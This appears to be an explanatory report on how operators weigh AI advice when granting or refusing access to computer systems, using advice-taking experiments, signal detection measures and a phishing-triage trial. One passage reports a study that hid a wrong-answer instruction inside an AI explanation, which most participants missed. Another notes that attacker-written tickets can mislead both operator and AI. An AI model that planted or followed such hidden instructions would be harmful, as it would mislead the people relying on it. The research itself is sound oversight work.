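# How people weigh confident AI advice when deciding on access to computer systems

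## Access decisions and the experiments on taking advice

An access decision is a choice to grant, refuse, keep or revoke a person's or program's permission to use a computer system, its data or its functions. Organisations make these decisions when somebody joins or changes jobs, when auditors want proof that old permissions have been removed, and when a program requests an action outside its standing permissions. The operator is the person who makes the final decision. Many operators now have an advisor, a person or AI system whose recommendation they see before they decide.

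Language models can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident wording as fact, which makes the errors hard to spot (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Psychology, which has a standard experiment on taking advice, and security research are both relevant to how operators weigh such advice, but the two fields have had little to do with each other.

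### Four access decisions

An engineer might need administrator rights for an afternoon. In Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins, an organisation can make the engineer eligible for a powerful role and still require approval each time the engineer activates it. The named approvers get an email, and the first to respond decides. Nobody can approve their own request, and a request that no one approves within 24 hours expires. The request states the role, the duration and a written justification. In Microsoft's published sample data, the request is for five and a half hours and the justification is "test". The sample approval gives "Trusted User" as its reason. These are placeholders, but they illustrate how little information an approver may have.

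That workflow has no AI advisor, but other products add one. SailPoint's identity-management software, as described in its guide *Access Recommendations*, uses machine learning to group employees with similar permissions. The approver sees a tick if more than 70% of the requester's peer group already have the access, a thumbs-down if 70% or fewer do, and no icon if the requester has no comparable peers. Access that 69% of peers hold therefore gets the same thumbs-down as access that nobody else holds. The icon measures how common a permission is, which is only a proxy for whether this person needs it. If a whole team has kept its permissions from an old project, the tick still appears. SailPoint can also show approvers what share of the requester's team used the underlying system in the past 90 days, along with any rule violations. Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests & Preventive Controls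 with GenAI* demonstrates an AI-written briefing that explains to the approver what the requested role does.

An access review is a periodic check in which managers or system owners confirm or revoke permissions already granted. *Optimizing Access Recertifications* (Gupta, 2025) describes yearly, half-yearly and quarterly cycles, with the riskiest permissions reviewed quarterly. The reviewer goes through a list and decides whether each person still needs each permission. The advice reviewers receive can be very simple. ManageEngine's *How to manage permissions using access reviews in Microsoft Entra ID* describes a setting that recommends approval for anyone who signed in during the last 30 days and denial for everyone else, and an option to apply the recommendation automatically if the reviewer never responds. Ping Identity, another vendor, shows reviewers a green, yellow or red icon for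 high, middle or low confidence, and treats low confidence as "not recommended". A red icon alone therefore doesn't tell reviewers whether the system has high confidence that the access is wrong or only low confidence that it is right.

Microsoft's Access Review Agent, a trial product that the company withdrew in March 2026 after customer feedback, produced an "approve" or "deny" verdict for each item and guided the reviewer through the list in a chat window. According to Microsoft, a fixed scoring rule produced the verdict from signals such as recent sign-ins, employment status, earlier review decisions and how closely the person's profile matched those of others with the same access. A language model then turned those signals into a readable justification, which had no influence on the verdict. Reviewers could not see some of the signals anywhere else, so they could not always check a justification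 they doubted.

A sign-in policy sets the conditions for logging in to an account, such as a second proof of identity. Changing one affects many people at once. Microsoft offers an AI agent that scans an organisation's policies every 24 hours, looks for users and applications that no policy covers, and suggests new policies or changes to existing ones. A security administrator decides whether to accept the suggestions. New policies start in a report-only mode, which lets the organisation observe their likely effect before enforcing them, and existing policies stay as they are until an administrator approves the change. According to Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent*, the administrator can see a plain-language summary of the agent's reasoning, the affected users, a graph of the likely impact with sample sign-ins, and the exact changes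 to the policy. This is far more evidence than the engineer's approver gets, but the administrator can ignore nearly all of it and apply the suggestion with one click.

The last case is an AI agent that needs approval to run a command. It shows a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action before it runs, to the operator. The operator is the person supervising the agent, often a programmer in the middle of other work. hoop.dev, which sells software for these approvals, describes a chat message that shows which agent started the action, what it would change and the surrounding context. The operator can approve, deny or adjust the action. The request already contains a recommendation, because an agent that asks to export a database is also recommending that the operator approve the export. The applicant and the advisor are therefore the same system, unlike in the cases of the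 engineer, the review list and the sign-in policy.

Research on AI advice covers only some access decisions. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) reviews only AI that gives input and leaves the decision to a person. It excludes AI that acts on its own and AI that acts until a human overseer overrides it. An agent that waits at every prompt is close to the kind included, but it falls outside the review once the operator lets it continue without asking.

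### Least privilege and the two errors

Security staff judge all these decisions by the principle of least privilege, which is that people and programs should have only the access their work requires. Gupta gives the example of a software developer who may need the development database but should not have administrator rights on the systems customers use. People tend to end up with more access than they need because they keep their old access when they change roles, or ask for something once and never give it back.

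Operators applying the principle can err by granting access they should deny or by refusing access that somebody needs. Microsoft's sign-in agent checks existing policies for both problems. It flags policies with too many exceptions, which leave gaps in coverage, and policies with no exceptions, which can lock an organisation out of its own systems.

A wrong refusal usually comes to light sooner than a wrong grant, because it blocks someone who is trying to work, and that person complains. Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management* also describes an automatic notice to requesters whose request expires without an answer, who then have to apply again. A wrong grant prompts no comparable complaint or notice. The recipient is satisfied or never notices the extra permission, which can sit unused until an attacker takes over the account. Approvers can undo an approval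 later, but only if somebody suspects it was a mistake. In the engineer's case, Entra alerts senior administrators when an approved role becomes active, but it does so whether or not the grant was right.

This asymmetry is inferred from how the systems work rather than measured, and it has exceptions. If a reviewer revokes a permission that an accountant uses only at the close of the financial year, months may pass before anyone objects. If an agent's approved command deletes a live database, people will probably notice within minutes. Still, the asymmetry seems to hold for most grants of standing access. Operators who learn from complaints therefore learn mostly about refusals, and the easiest way for them to stop the complaints is to approve more requests.

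### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers usually trace the standard experiment on advice to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). Earlier work had mostly studied individuals deciding alone or groups deciding together. In a judge-advisor system, others contribute opinions and one person decides, an arrangement common in organisations. This report calls the "judge" in these experiments the operator. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the early studies, and *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from 2006 to 2020.

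In a typical session, the participant answers a question alone, such as how far apart two cities are, then sees someone else's answer as advice, and finally keeps or revises the first answer. Someone who starts at 400 kilometres, sees advice of 600 and settles on 480 has moved 80 of the 200 kilometres towards the advice. Researchers call that share, here 40%, the weight of advice. They can also compare both answers with the true distance to find out whether the advice helped.

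Researchers can measure the influence of advice by recording an operator's judgment before the advice arrives and seeing which decisions change afterward. Suppose an operator approves 95 of 100 requests that carry an approving tick. Without that first judgment, the log looks the same whether the operator relied on the tick every time or read each request, ignored the tick and came to the same conclusion.

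The AI-assisted products described above show the recommendation together with the request, so there is no earlier judgment to compare with the operator's final decision. Approval rates alone are therefore not enough to determine how much the AI contributed. Researchers can compare operators who see advice with similar operators who do not, but this gives an average effect for the group and does not identify which individual decisions the advice changed. Asking for an answer before showing the advice also has a drawback. People may defend a view they have just committed to, so laboratory experiments could understate how readily operators follow advice when they have not formed a view of their own.

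Operators can sometimes grant a narrower or shorter permission than the one requested, but they usually have to choose yes or no. Unlike distance estimates, these choices have no midpoint, so researchers keep the three steps but use a different measure. In one laboratory task, participants see two boxes of dots on a screen for 300 milliseconds, then say which box held more and how sure they are. They then receive advice and make a final choice. Researchers measure how often people switch to the advisor's answer in trials where their first choice differed from it. If an operator and an advisor disagree on 40 requests and the operator changes sides on 10, the switch rate is 25%. When the two agree from the start, any effect of the advice can show only in the participant's confidence. Confidence ratings also show smaller changes, such as when somebody sticks to "refuse" but drops from 90% sure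 to 60%.

When an operator and an advisor disagree on a choice between two options, exactly one of them is right. Every disagreement is therefore a chance for either over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, or under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. The switch rate alone mixes the two, so it does not separate operators who pick out the good advice (discrimination) from those who accept a lot of advice (a low acceptance threshold). Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling. An operator who clicks "approve" whenever the AI recommends it is relying on the AI, even if they say in a survey that they distrust it.

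### What the laboratory leaves out

About 82% of the articles in the review by Kämmer and colleagues report laboratory experiments. The decision makers are typically students or other laypeople who work alone. Their advisors are anonymous strangers they have never dealt with before and will not deal with again. The decision makers rarely choose whether to receive advice, and they decide within minutes. The stakes are often a small payment right after the session.

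Access decisions differ from the laboratory tasks in volume. Gupta describes reviewers who face so many items that they approve without checking, a habit known as rubber-stamping, and Microsoft blames the same habit on long lists with little context. Both accounts come from people who work on such systems, and neither includes a measurement. Access decisions also come with time pressure, since the engineer's approver has 24 hours and a permission prompt holds up the agent's task until somebody answers. According to SailPoint's guide, reviewers and approvers remain responsible for their decisions whatever the icon shows. Auditors may later read the record. Laboratory tasks have an answer key, while an operator who wrongly grants access may never find out. The tasks also seldom include an opponent, whereas an attacker with a stolen account can write a sensible justification for an access request.

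The combined effect of these conditions is hard to predict. High volume and missing feedback probably make people accept more of the AI's recommendations. Accountability could make an operator more careful, or it could make following the AI attractive because the operator can blame its recommendation if something goes wrong. When a laboratory study finds that a cue such as an advisor's confidence influences people, it is reasonable to expect the same cue to matter in access work, but the study is a poor guide to how large the effect will be on the fortieth item of a review.

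Field research does not fill the gap. In most of the organisational studies in the same review, managers and chief executives recalled how they took advice on strategy or new products, decisions that can take months. An access decision is as quick as a laboratory trial but involves people in an organisation who know each other and have jobs to protect, so it only partly resembles the decisions studied in either kind of research.

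Few experiments have given confident AI advice to people making access decisions, so most of the evidence comes from separate studies of AI advice and of access decisions. Baines and colleagues found 120 relevant articles on AI advice, in a literature that covers fields such as finance and medicine. Security researchers have often studied access decisions made without an advisor. For example, *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) reports interviews about access reviews, which brought up problems of scale, technical complexity and human error. It also reports a test in which 340 participants used either a new review screen or one of two commercial systems. The new screen made the work more efficient in five of seven scenarios. It made people's actions more accurate in one scenario and less accurate in another.

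Each study from here on has one of two labels. In a security study, people handle permissions, sign-in policies, security alerts or an agent's requests, with or without advice. A general advice study tests how people use advice from a person or an AI in some other kind of task.

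## Measuring whether people tell right advice from wrong

Advice can be right or wrong, and an operator can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Hit (right decision) | Under-reliance (wrong decision) |
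| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, or false alarm (wrong decision) | Correct rejection (right decision) |

Over-reliance can lead an operator to wrongly grant access by accepting a mistaken "approve", or to wrongly refuse it by accepting a mistaken "deny". These errors usually differ in how much harm they do, so researchers learn more from separate tables for "approve" and "deny" recommendations. They also have to know which recommendations were wrong. An ordinary access log doesn't show this, so some researchers plant errors in their trials.

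### Accuracy, acceptance and trust

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI, 16 of which reported accuracy. Accuracy counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it can rise because people reject more wrong advice or because they accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

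The second happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a general advice study by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026). They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. People with the fuller display accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more accurate overall because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behavior would have made both groups about 56% accurate. Both groups would have reached 75% accuracy by accepting all the advice.

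High accuracy doesn't show that people examined the advice, either. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) studied AI advice outside access decisions, asking 283 participants to predict which university students would drop out. They were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in an AI explanation, and 87% of those who received it missed it. This probably overstates how little people read, because the instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer. Still, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

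Acceptance rates don't measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI advises on 100 access requests and 90 of its recommendations are right. An operator who rejects only the ten wrong recommendations has the same acceptance rate as one who rejects ten at random and, on average, accepts nine of the ten wrong ones. Weight of advice, the equivalent measure for numerical estimates, has the same limitation.

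Trust ratings are a less direct measure of what people decide. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory can measure how well people tell right advice from wrong separately from their threshold for accepting it. It models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes a threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using the theory to study how well people catch an AI's errors.

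Applied to advice, the theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but the two groups overlap, so some wrong ones look better than some right ones. The operator accepts every recommendation that looks sounder than a certain cut-off. Two numbers then describe the operator's behavior, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

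d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate, the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong advice accepted. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The first number, d', measures discrimination as the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on the operator. An operator with a d' of 0 accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second number, c, measures the acceptance threshold. It is positive for an operator who tends to reject advice and negative for one who tends to accept it.

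An operator who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. Another who accepts 98% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has almost the same d', about 2.05, but a c of about −1. The second operator is about as good at telling right advice from wrong but accepts more of both. By the same calculation, d' in the used-car study was 0.31 with the simple display and 0.38 with the full one, while c fell from −0.31 to −0.56, so nearly all the change was in the threshold, c.

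The formulas assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width, which researchers rarely check in studies of this kind. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Researchers therefore need many wrong recommendations per person to measure individuals, and often have to calculate d' for a whole group instead.

The sign of c depends on what a study defines as the signal. For Langer and colleagues, the signal is an error by the AI, and the response is to report it. This definition leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c would describe someone who tends to accept advice. Other studies apply the theory to the task itself. Benk and Miller (2026) ran a general advice study with 290 participants, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, in which people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme.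 A hit meant correctly saying the theme was present. People who received AI recommendations were no more accurate than people without AI, and their d' was no different, but their c was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. They needed less evidence before saying yes, so they made a different mix of errors, which the accuracy scores did not show.

### Microsoft's phishing-triage trial

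*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a security study at Microsoft, provides the data to calculate both numbers for professionals. It tested an AI agent that sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. Most of these emails are harmless, but some are phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The analysts in the trial did not grant permissions, but a wrong "benign" verdict resembles a wrong recommendation to grant access because accepting either may let an attacker in.

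Bono randomly assigned 167 external security analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. The control group of 52 saw no AI output and got the emails in random order. The advice group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict with each email and could open a short explanation. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. This group saw the emails with malicious verdicts first. The other 59 analysts got the emails in the same order as the advice group but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

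The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono introduced some by reversing the verdict on certain emails and replacing the explanation with one that did not obviously conflict with the content. Each queue had four malicious and 19 benign emails with correct verdicts, plus one malicious email labelled benign and one benign email labelled malicious. These proportions match the accuracy figures that Bono gave the advice group.

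The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so how often its answers matched them shows how often analysts reach the same conclusion on their own. The percentages in the table are Bono's, and d' and c are calculated from them.

| Agent's verdict | Group | Agreed when the verdict was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Saw verdicts | 86% | 46% | 1.18 | −0.49 |
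| Benign | Control | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | +0.28 |
| Malicious | Saw verdicts | 88% | 54% | 1.07 | −0.64 |
| Malicious | Control | 82% | 48% | 0.97 | −0.43 |

For benign verdicts in the advice group, z(86%) is 1.08 and z(46%) is −0.10. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d' of 1.18. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing its sign gives a c of −0.49. In the control group, z(65%) is 0.39 and z(17%) is −0.95, which gives 1.34 and +0.28. (If "malicious" counts as the signal, the same change in c runs from −0.28 to +0.49.)

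Seeing a benign verdict therefore made analysts much more willing to call an email benign, whether or not it was. It did not make them better at telling which benign verdicts were wrong, even though they could also examine an explanation. The slightly lower d' is not good evidence that the advice made them worse at this. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so the 46% represents about 26 of 56 people and the 17% about 9 of 52. The difference in d' is only 0.16, and sampling error in those two percentages alone gives it a standard error of roughly 0.27. The change in c, 0.77, is far too large for sampling error to explain.

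Malicious verdicts had less effect than benign ones. Analysts who saw them agreed with them about six percentage points more often than the control group did, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, and neither difference was statistically significant. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. That seems fair, although the trial had so few planted errors that it could have missed a moderate effect. The pattern also makes sense because a malicious verdict gives an analyst something to investigate, while a benign one suggests there is nothing to find.

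The comparison has two other weaknesses. The advice group saw the suspicious emails first, then 20 benign verdicts in a row, while the control group saw a random mix. That order may explain some of the readiness to accept benign verdicts. Data on the third group would have helped to settle this, but Bono's breakdown by type of verdict doesn't include it. The planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the agent had originally classified those emails correctly and 83% of the control group recognised the malicious ones. Real AI errors often occur on cases that people find hard too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found signs of this in ten general advice datasets. When a person disagreed with an AI that was wrong, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer also disagreed with it only 47% of the time.

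The advice looks much better when measured by how well analysts told malicious emails from benign ones. On average, analysts with advice caught the four malicious emails on which the advice was right 88% of the time and the one on which it was wrong 54% of the time, or 81% across all five. They wrongly flagged 16% of the 20 benign emails. The 81% and 16% rates give a d' of about 1.9 for the emails. The control group caught 82% of the malicious emails but wrongly flagged 36% of the benign ones, for a d' of about 1.3. Overall accuracy, calculated from the same rates, was 83% with advice and 68% without.

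These results are compatible because an analyst who adopts the verdicts of an accurate agent will sort emails better, even if the analyst cannot spot its mistakes. The agent was right about 23 of the 25 emails, or 92%, so an analyst who followed every verdict would have scored higher than the advice group did. The advice group's gain came entirely from fewer false alarms on harmless emails. Analysts with advice missed about as many malicious emails as those without it, but more of the emails they missed were ones the agent had wrongly cleared.

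In Microsoft's product, the agent closes every report that it judges benign, so analysts do not normally see those emails. To estimate the effect of this rule, Bono used the analysts' answers for emails that the agent judged malicious and the agent's verdicts for the rest. If the agent were as accurate as it was on the original collection, analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With the less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the estimate was 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not having to read the emails judged benign, and the rest came from the verdicts and explanations.

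Bono supports having analysts review only the emails the agent flags, because they mostly agree with its benign verdicts and showing them those emails adds little protection. But the advice group overturned 54% of the wrong benign verdicts. If the agent misses one malicious email in five, as in the trial, analysts who review everything catch about 81% of attacks, and analysts who review only the flagged emails catch about 70%. Bono found that the lower rate was not statistically significantly different from the control group's 79%, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a security team.

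### What the two errors cost

Whether those extra catches are worth the work depends on the cost of a missed attack compared with the cost of a false alarm. The same reasoning gives a rule for access decisions. Let p be the chance that granting a request would be wrong. If the operator grants it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a wrong grant. If the operator refuses, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong refusal. Refusing is cheaper when

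p × cost of wrong grant > (1 − p) × cost of wrong refusal

which rearranges to

p > cost of wrong refusal / (cost of wrong refusal + cost of wrong grant)

If wrongly granting access and wrongly refusing it are equally harmful, the operator should refuse when the probability that a request is illegitimate is above 50%. If a wrong grant does 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The operator should then refuse a request that has a 10% chance of being illegitimate, even though nine out of ten such refusals will be wrong. The rule assumes that the operator can only grant or refuse access and that right decisions do no harm. If the operator can also ask the requester a question or grant access for an hour, one of those options may be better.

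Bono's trial gave analysts four points for each malicious email they correctly identified and one point for each benign email. Missing an attack therefore lost them four times as many points as a false alarm, so they should have called an email malicious whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. According to the accuracy figures Bono gave them, that chance was 80% after the AI's verdict was "malicious" and 5% after it was "benign". An analyst with no other evidence would therefore have scored best by following every verdict. If malicious emails had been worth 20 points instead of four, the threshold would have fallen to just under 5%, and the same analyst should have called every email malicious, even after a benign verdict.

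Most analysts have evidence of their own, but it has to be strong to outweigh the verdict. Raising the chance of an attack from 5% to 20% takes evidence that is about 4.75 times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a benign one. Overturning a malicious verdict takes evidence that is 16 times as likely to appear in a benign email as in a malicious one. A rational operator should therefore lean towards the system's verdict, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also concludes. This means a shift in c after people see advice is not in itself a sign of bias.

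By the trial's own scoring, the analysts did not shift far enough towards accepting benign verdicts, even though they accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. In signal detection theory, the threshold that earns the most points depends on the payoffs, on how often the advice is right and on d'. For someone with the advice group's d' of 1.18, the best c for benign verdicts would have been about −1.3. That person would accept 97% of right benign verdicts and 77% of wrong ones, and earn about 19.4 points from the 20 emails. Accepting every benign verdict would earn 19 points, and the advice group earned about 18.5 on average.

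Accepting a wrong recommendation is not always a mistake in judgment. It still counts as over-reliance, because the term describes only whether the operator accepted a piece of wrong advice. Assessing the operator's judgment also requires knowing what information they could have seen at the time and how much harm each error would do.

Whether the agent should close benign reports by itself also depends on these costs. At the trial's rates, an analyst who reviews 20 benign verdicts catches an extra 0.54 malicious emails on average and raises 2.66 false alarms. Leaving aside the analyst's time, the review is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about five times as much as a false alarm. Bono's ratio of four is just below that. Many organisations would put the cost of a successful attack far higher, and for them, some human review of benign verdicts is worthwhile by these numbers.

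### Reliance scores in research on AI advice

Studies of AI advice often use a different pair of measures, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes both as comparing a person's answers before and after the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer.

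Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this approach. Another ten used an older one, which compares only the advice with the final answer. If a person and an AI independently make the same mistake, the older approach counts it as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases.

For a choice between two options, RAIR is the signal-detection hit rate in cases where the person and the AI disagree, and RSR is 100% minus the false-alarm rate in those cases. Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a RAIR of 34% and an RSR of 80%. The corresponding d' of about 0.4 means that these people told right advice from wrong poorly, and the c of about +0.6 means that they were reluctant to change their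 minds.

The phishing analysts gave no answer before seeing the agent's verdict, but comparing them with the control group gives an estimate of the advice's effect. Berger and colleagues use this method for such studies. When a benign verdict was right, 35% of the control group disagreed with it, compared with 14% of the analysts who saw it. The advice therefore seems to have corrected 21 of every 35 people who would have been wrong, a RAIR of 60%. When a benign verdict was wrong, disagreement fell from 83% to 54%, so about 65% of those who would have been right stayed right. Both estimates assume that seeing a verdict made no one disagree who would otherwise have agreed.

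These estimates give a c of about +0.07, which means the analysts had almost no leaning either way. The table of trial results gives −0.49 for the same analysts and verdicts because it includes every email, even the many where the analysts would have agreed with the agent anyway. A c from a study of disagreements therefore isn't directly comparable with one from a study of all decisions.

RAIR and RSR are useful only as a pair, because someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never changes an answer has the reverse. If an interface raises one and lowers the other, researchers need d' to tell whether discrimination improved and the cost rule to tell whether the trade was worthwhile. Accepting more advice can help even people who are poor at telling right advice from wrong. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people trying to identify fake hotel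 reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have gained a lot by accepting more of its advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance on AI advice by its effect on payoffs. It compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI's, and knows the chance that each is right in every case. The reliance loss is the number of points this decision-maker would lose if it had to accept the AI's answers as often as the participants did. This loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The discrimination loss is the number of further points the participants lose by accepting advice in the wrong cases.

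Guo and colleagues applied this to a general advice study in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so a warning to trust the AI less would have helped little. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong.

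## How much weight people give to advice

The weight-of-advice experiments described here are general studies in which people estimate dates, judge patterns on a screen or predict what strangers will do. Their best-known result is that people move too little towards the advice. Whether that holds for an operator who receives an AI recommendation depends on how the operator forms a first opinion, what the AI bases its advice on and whether an answer between the two is possible.

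### The formula and its gaps

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an operator puts the risk that a request is fraudulent at 20%, sees that an AI puts it at 60%, and settles on 40%. The operator has given the advice a weight of (40 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the operator had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted the AI's estimate.

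If the AI's estimate had also been 20%, the formula would divide by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared patients with schizophrenia to a control group, left out the 2.33% of answers that were identical to the advice. This is unavoidable, but it discards the cases in which advice confirms what people think and makes them surer of it.

The formula can also give weights above 1 or below 0. In the example, a final estimate of 70%, beyond the advice, gives a weight of 1.25, and a final estimate of 10%, away from the advice, gives −0.25. Such estimates were rare in the experiments in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), where over 95% of final estimates in the first study fell between the first estimate and the advice. When the first estimate and the advice are close, even a small change can produce a large weight. An operator who starts at 20%, sees advice of 22%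 and ends at 25% has a weight of 2.5 after a change of only five points. Researchers usually cap weights at 1, though some allow larger ones.

The weight an operator gives to advice doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision. If the operator refuses every request with a risk above 30%, a weight of 0.5 on an AI estimate of 60% moves the operator's own estimate from 20% to 40% and turns a grant into a refusal. The same weight on an AI estimate of 24% would move it only to 22%, and the operator would still grant the request.

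### The best weight

To say that people give advice too little weight, researchers need to know the right amount. Suppose the operator and the advisor both estimate the same quantity. Their estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and independent, meaning that one person's error says nothing about the other's. Error variance is the average squared error. If the operator gives the advice a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the operator's error plus w times the advisor's, so

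final error variance = (1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where (1 − w) × own error variance equals w × advisor's error variance. Solving for w gives

w = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same formula differently in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. In their example, the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, so the advice should get a weight of 75%. The final estimate then has an error variance of 0.75, lower than the advisor's alone. When both are equally accurate, the best weight is 50% and the error variance halves. Advice from someone less accurate than the judge should still get some weight, because the two sets of errors partly cancel out.

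For a yes/no question, the equivalent is Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence. Suppose an operator is 70% sure that a request is legitimate, and the advisor is 90% accurate, meaning it approves 90% of legitimate requests and 10% of illegitimate ones. An approval is therefore nine times as likely for a legitimate request as for an illegitimate one. If the advisor approves the request, the operator's odds go from 70 to 30 to 630 to 30, or 21 to 1, so the operator should be about 95% sure.

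If an advisor says "90% likely to be legitimate" and the operator moves from 70% to 95%, the operator ends up more certain than either of them was alone. The advice then has a weight of about 1.3, and this overshoot can be the correct response to a probability. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) allowed weights of up to 5, partly to capture people who end up more confident than the advice.

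If the same advisor rejects the request, the odds that it is legitimate become 70 to 270, so the operator should be only 21% sure that it is. An operator who only wants to be right should switch to the advisor's answer whenever the advisor's accuracy exceeds the operator's own certainty. Someone who is 95% sure, with good reason, should overrule a 90% accurate advisor.

### When both read the same ticket

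Both calculations assume independent errors. In access work, the operator and the AI often read the same ticket, and an attacker may have written it. A false justification that persuades the operator will probably persuade the AI too.

Suppose the operator's 70% comes from a convincing ticket, and that among requests with tickets this convincing, the AI approves 95% of the legitimate ones and 60% of the illegitimate ones. The AI can still be 90% accurate overall, because most illegitimate requests come with poor tickets that it rejects. Its approval multiplies the odds that the request is legitimate by 95/60, or about 1.6, instead of by nine, so the operator should be 79% sure instead of 95%. If the AI approved every request with a convincing ticket, its approval would give no further evidence and the operator should stay at 70%.

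The difference between 95% and 79% can reverse the decision. When a wrong grant does 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the operator should refuse any request with more than a 4.8% chance of being illegitimate. If the probability that the request is legitimate is 21 in 22 (about 95%), the risk is 4.5% and the operator should grant access. If it is 79%, the risk is 21% and the operator should refuse. An operator who treats the AI's advice as a second opinion, when the AI has only reread the evidence behind the first opinion, will wrongly grant access despite reasoning correctly from the AI's published accuracy.

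Averaging two equally accurate numerical estimates halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. An AI that checks sign-in records or employment status that the operator hasn't looked at is therefore a better second opinion than an equally accurate AI that summarises the ticket.

Operators can also make advice less independent by revealing their own view when they ask for it, for example by typing "this looks fine to me, do you agree?" into a chat window. Jack Soll and colleagues note in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2026), an article listed in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, that advice improves accuracy most when advisors form their own judgments, yet people seeking advice sometimes reveal their preliminary conclusions.

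### Discounting, averaging and choosing

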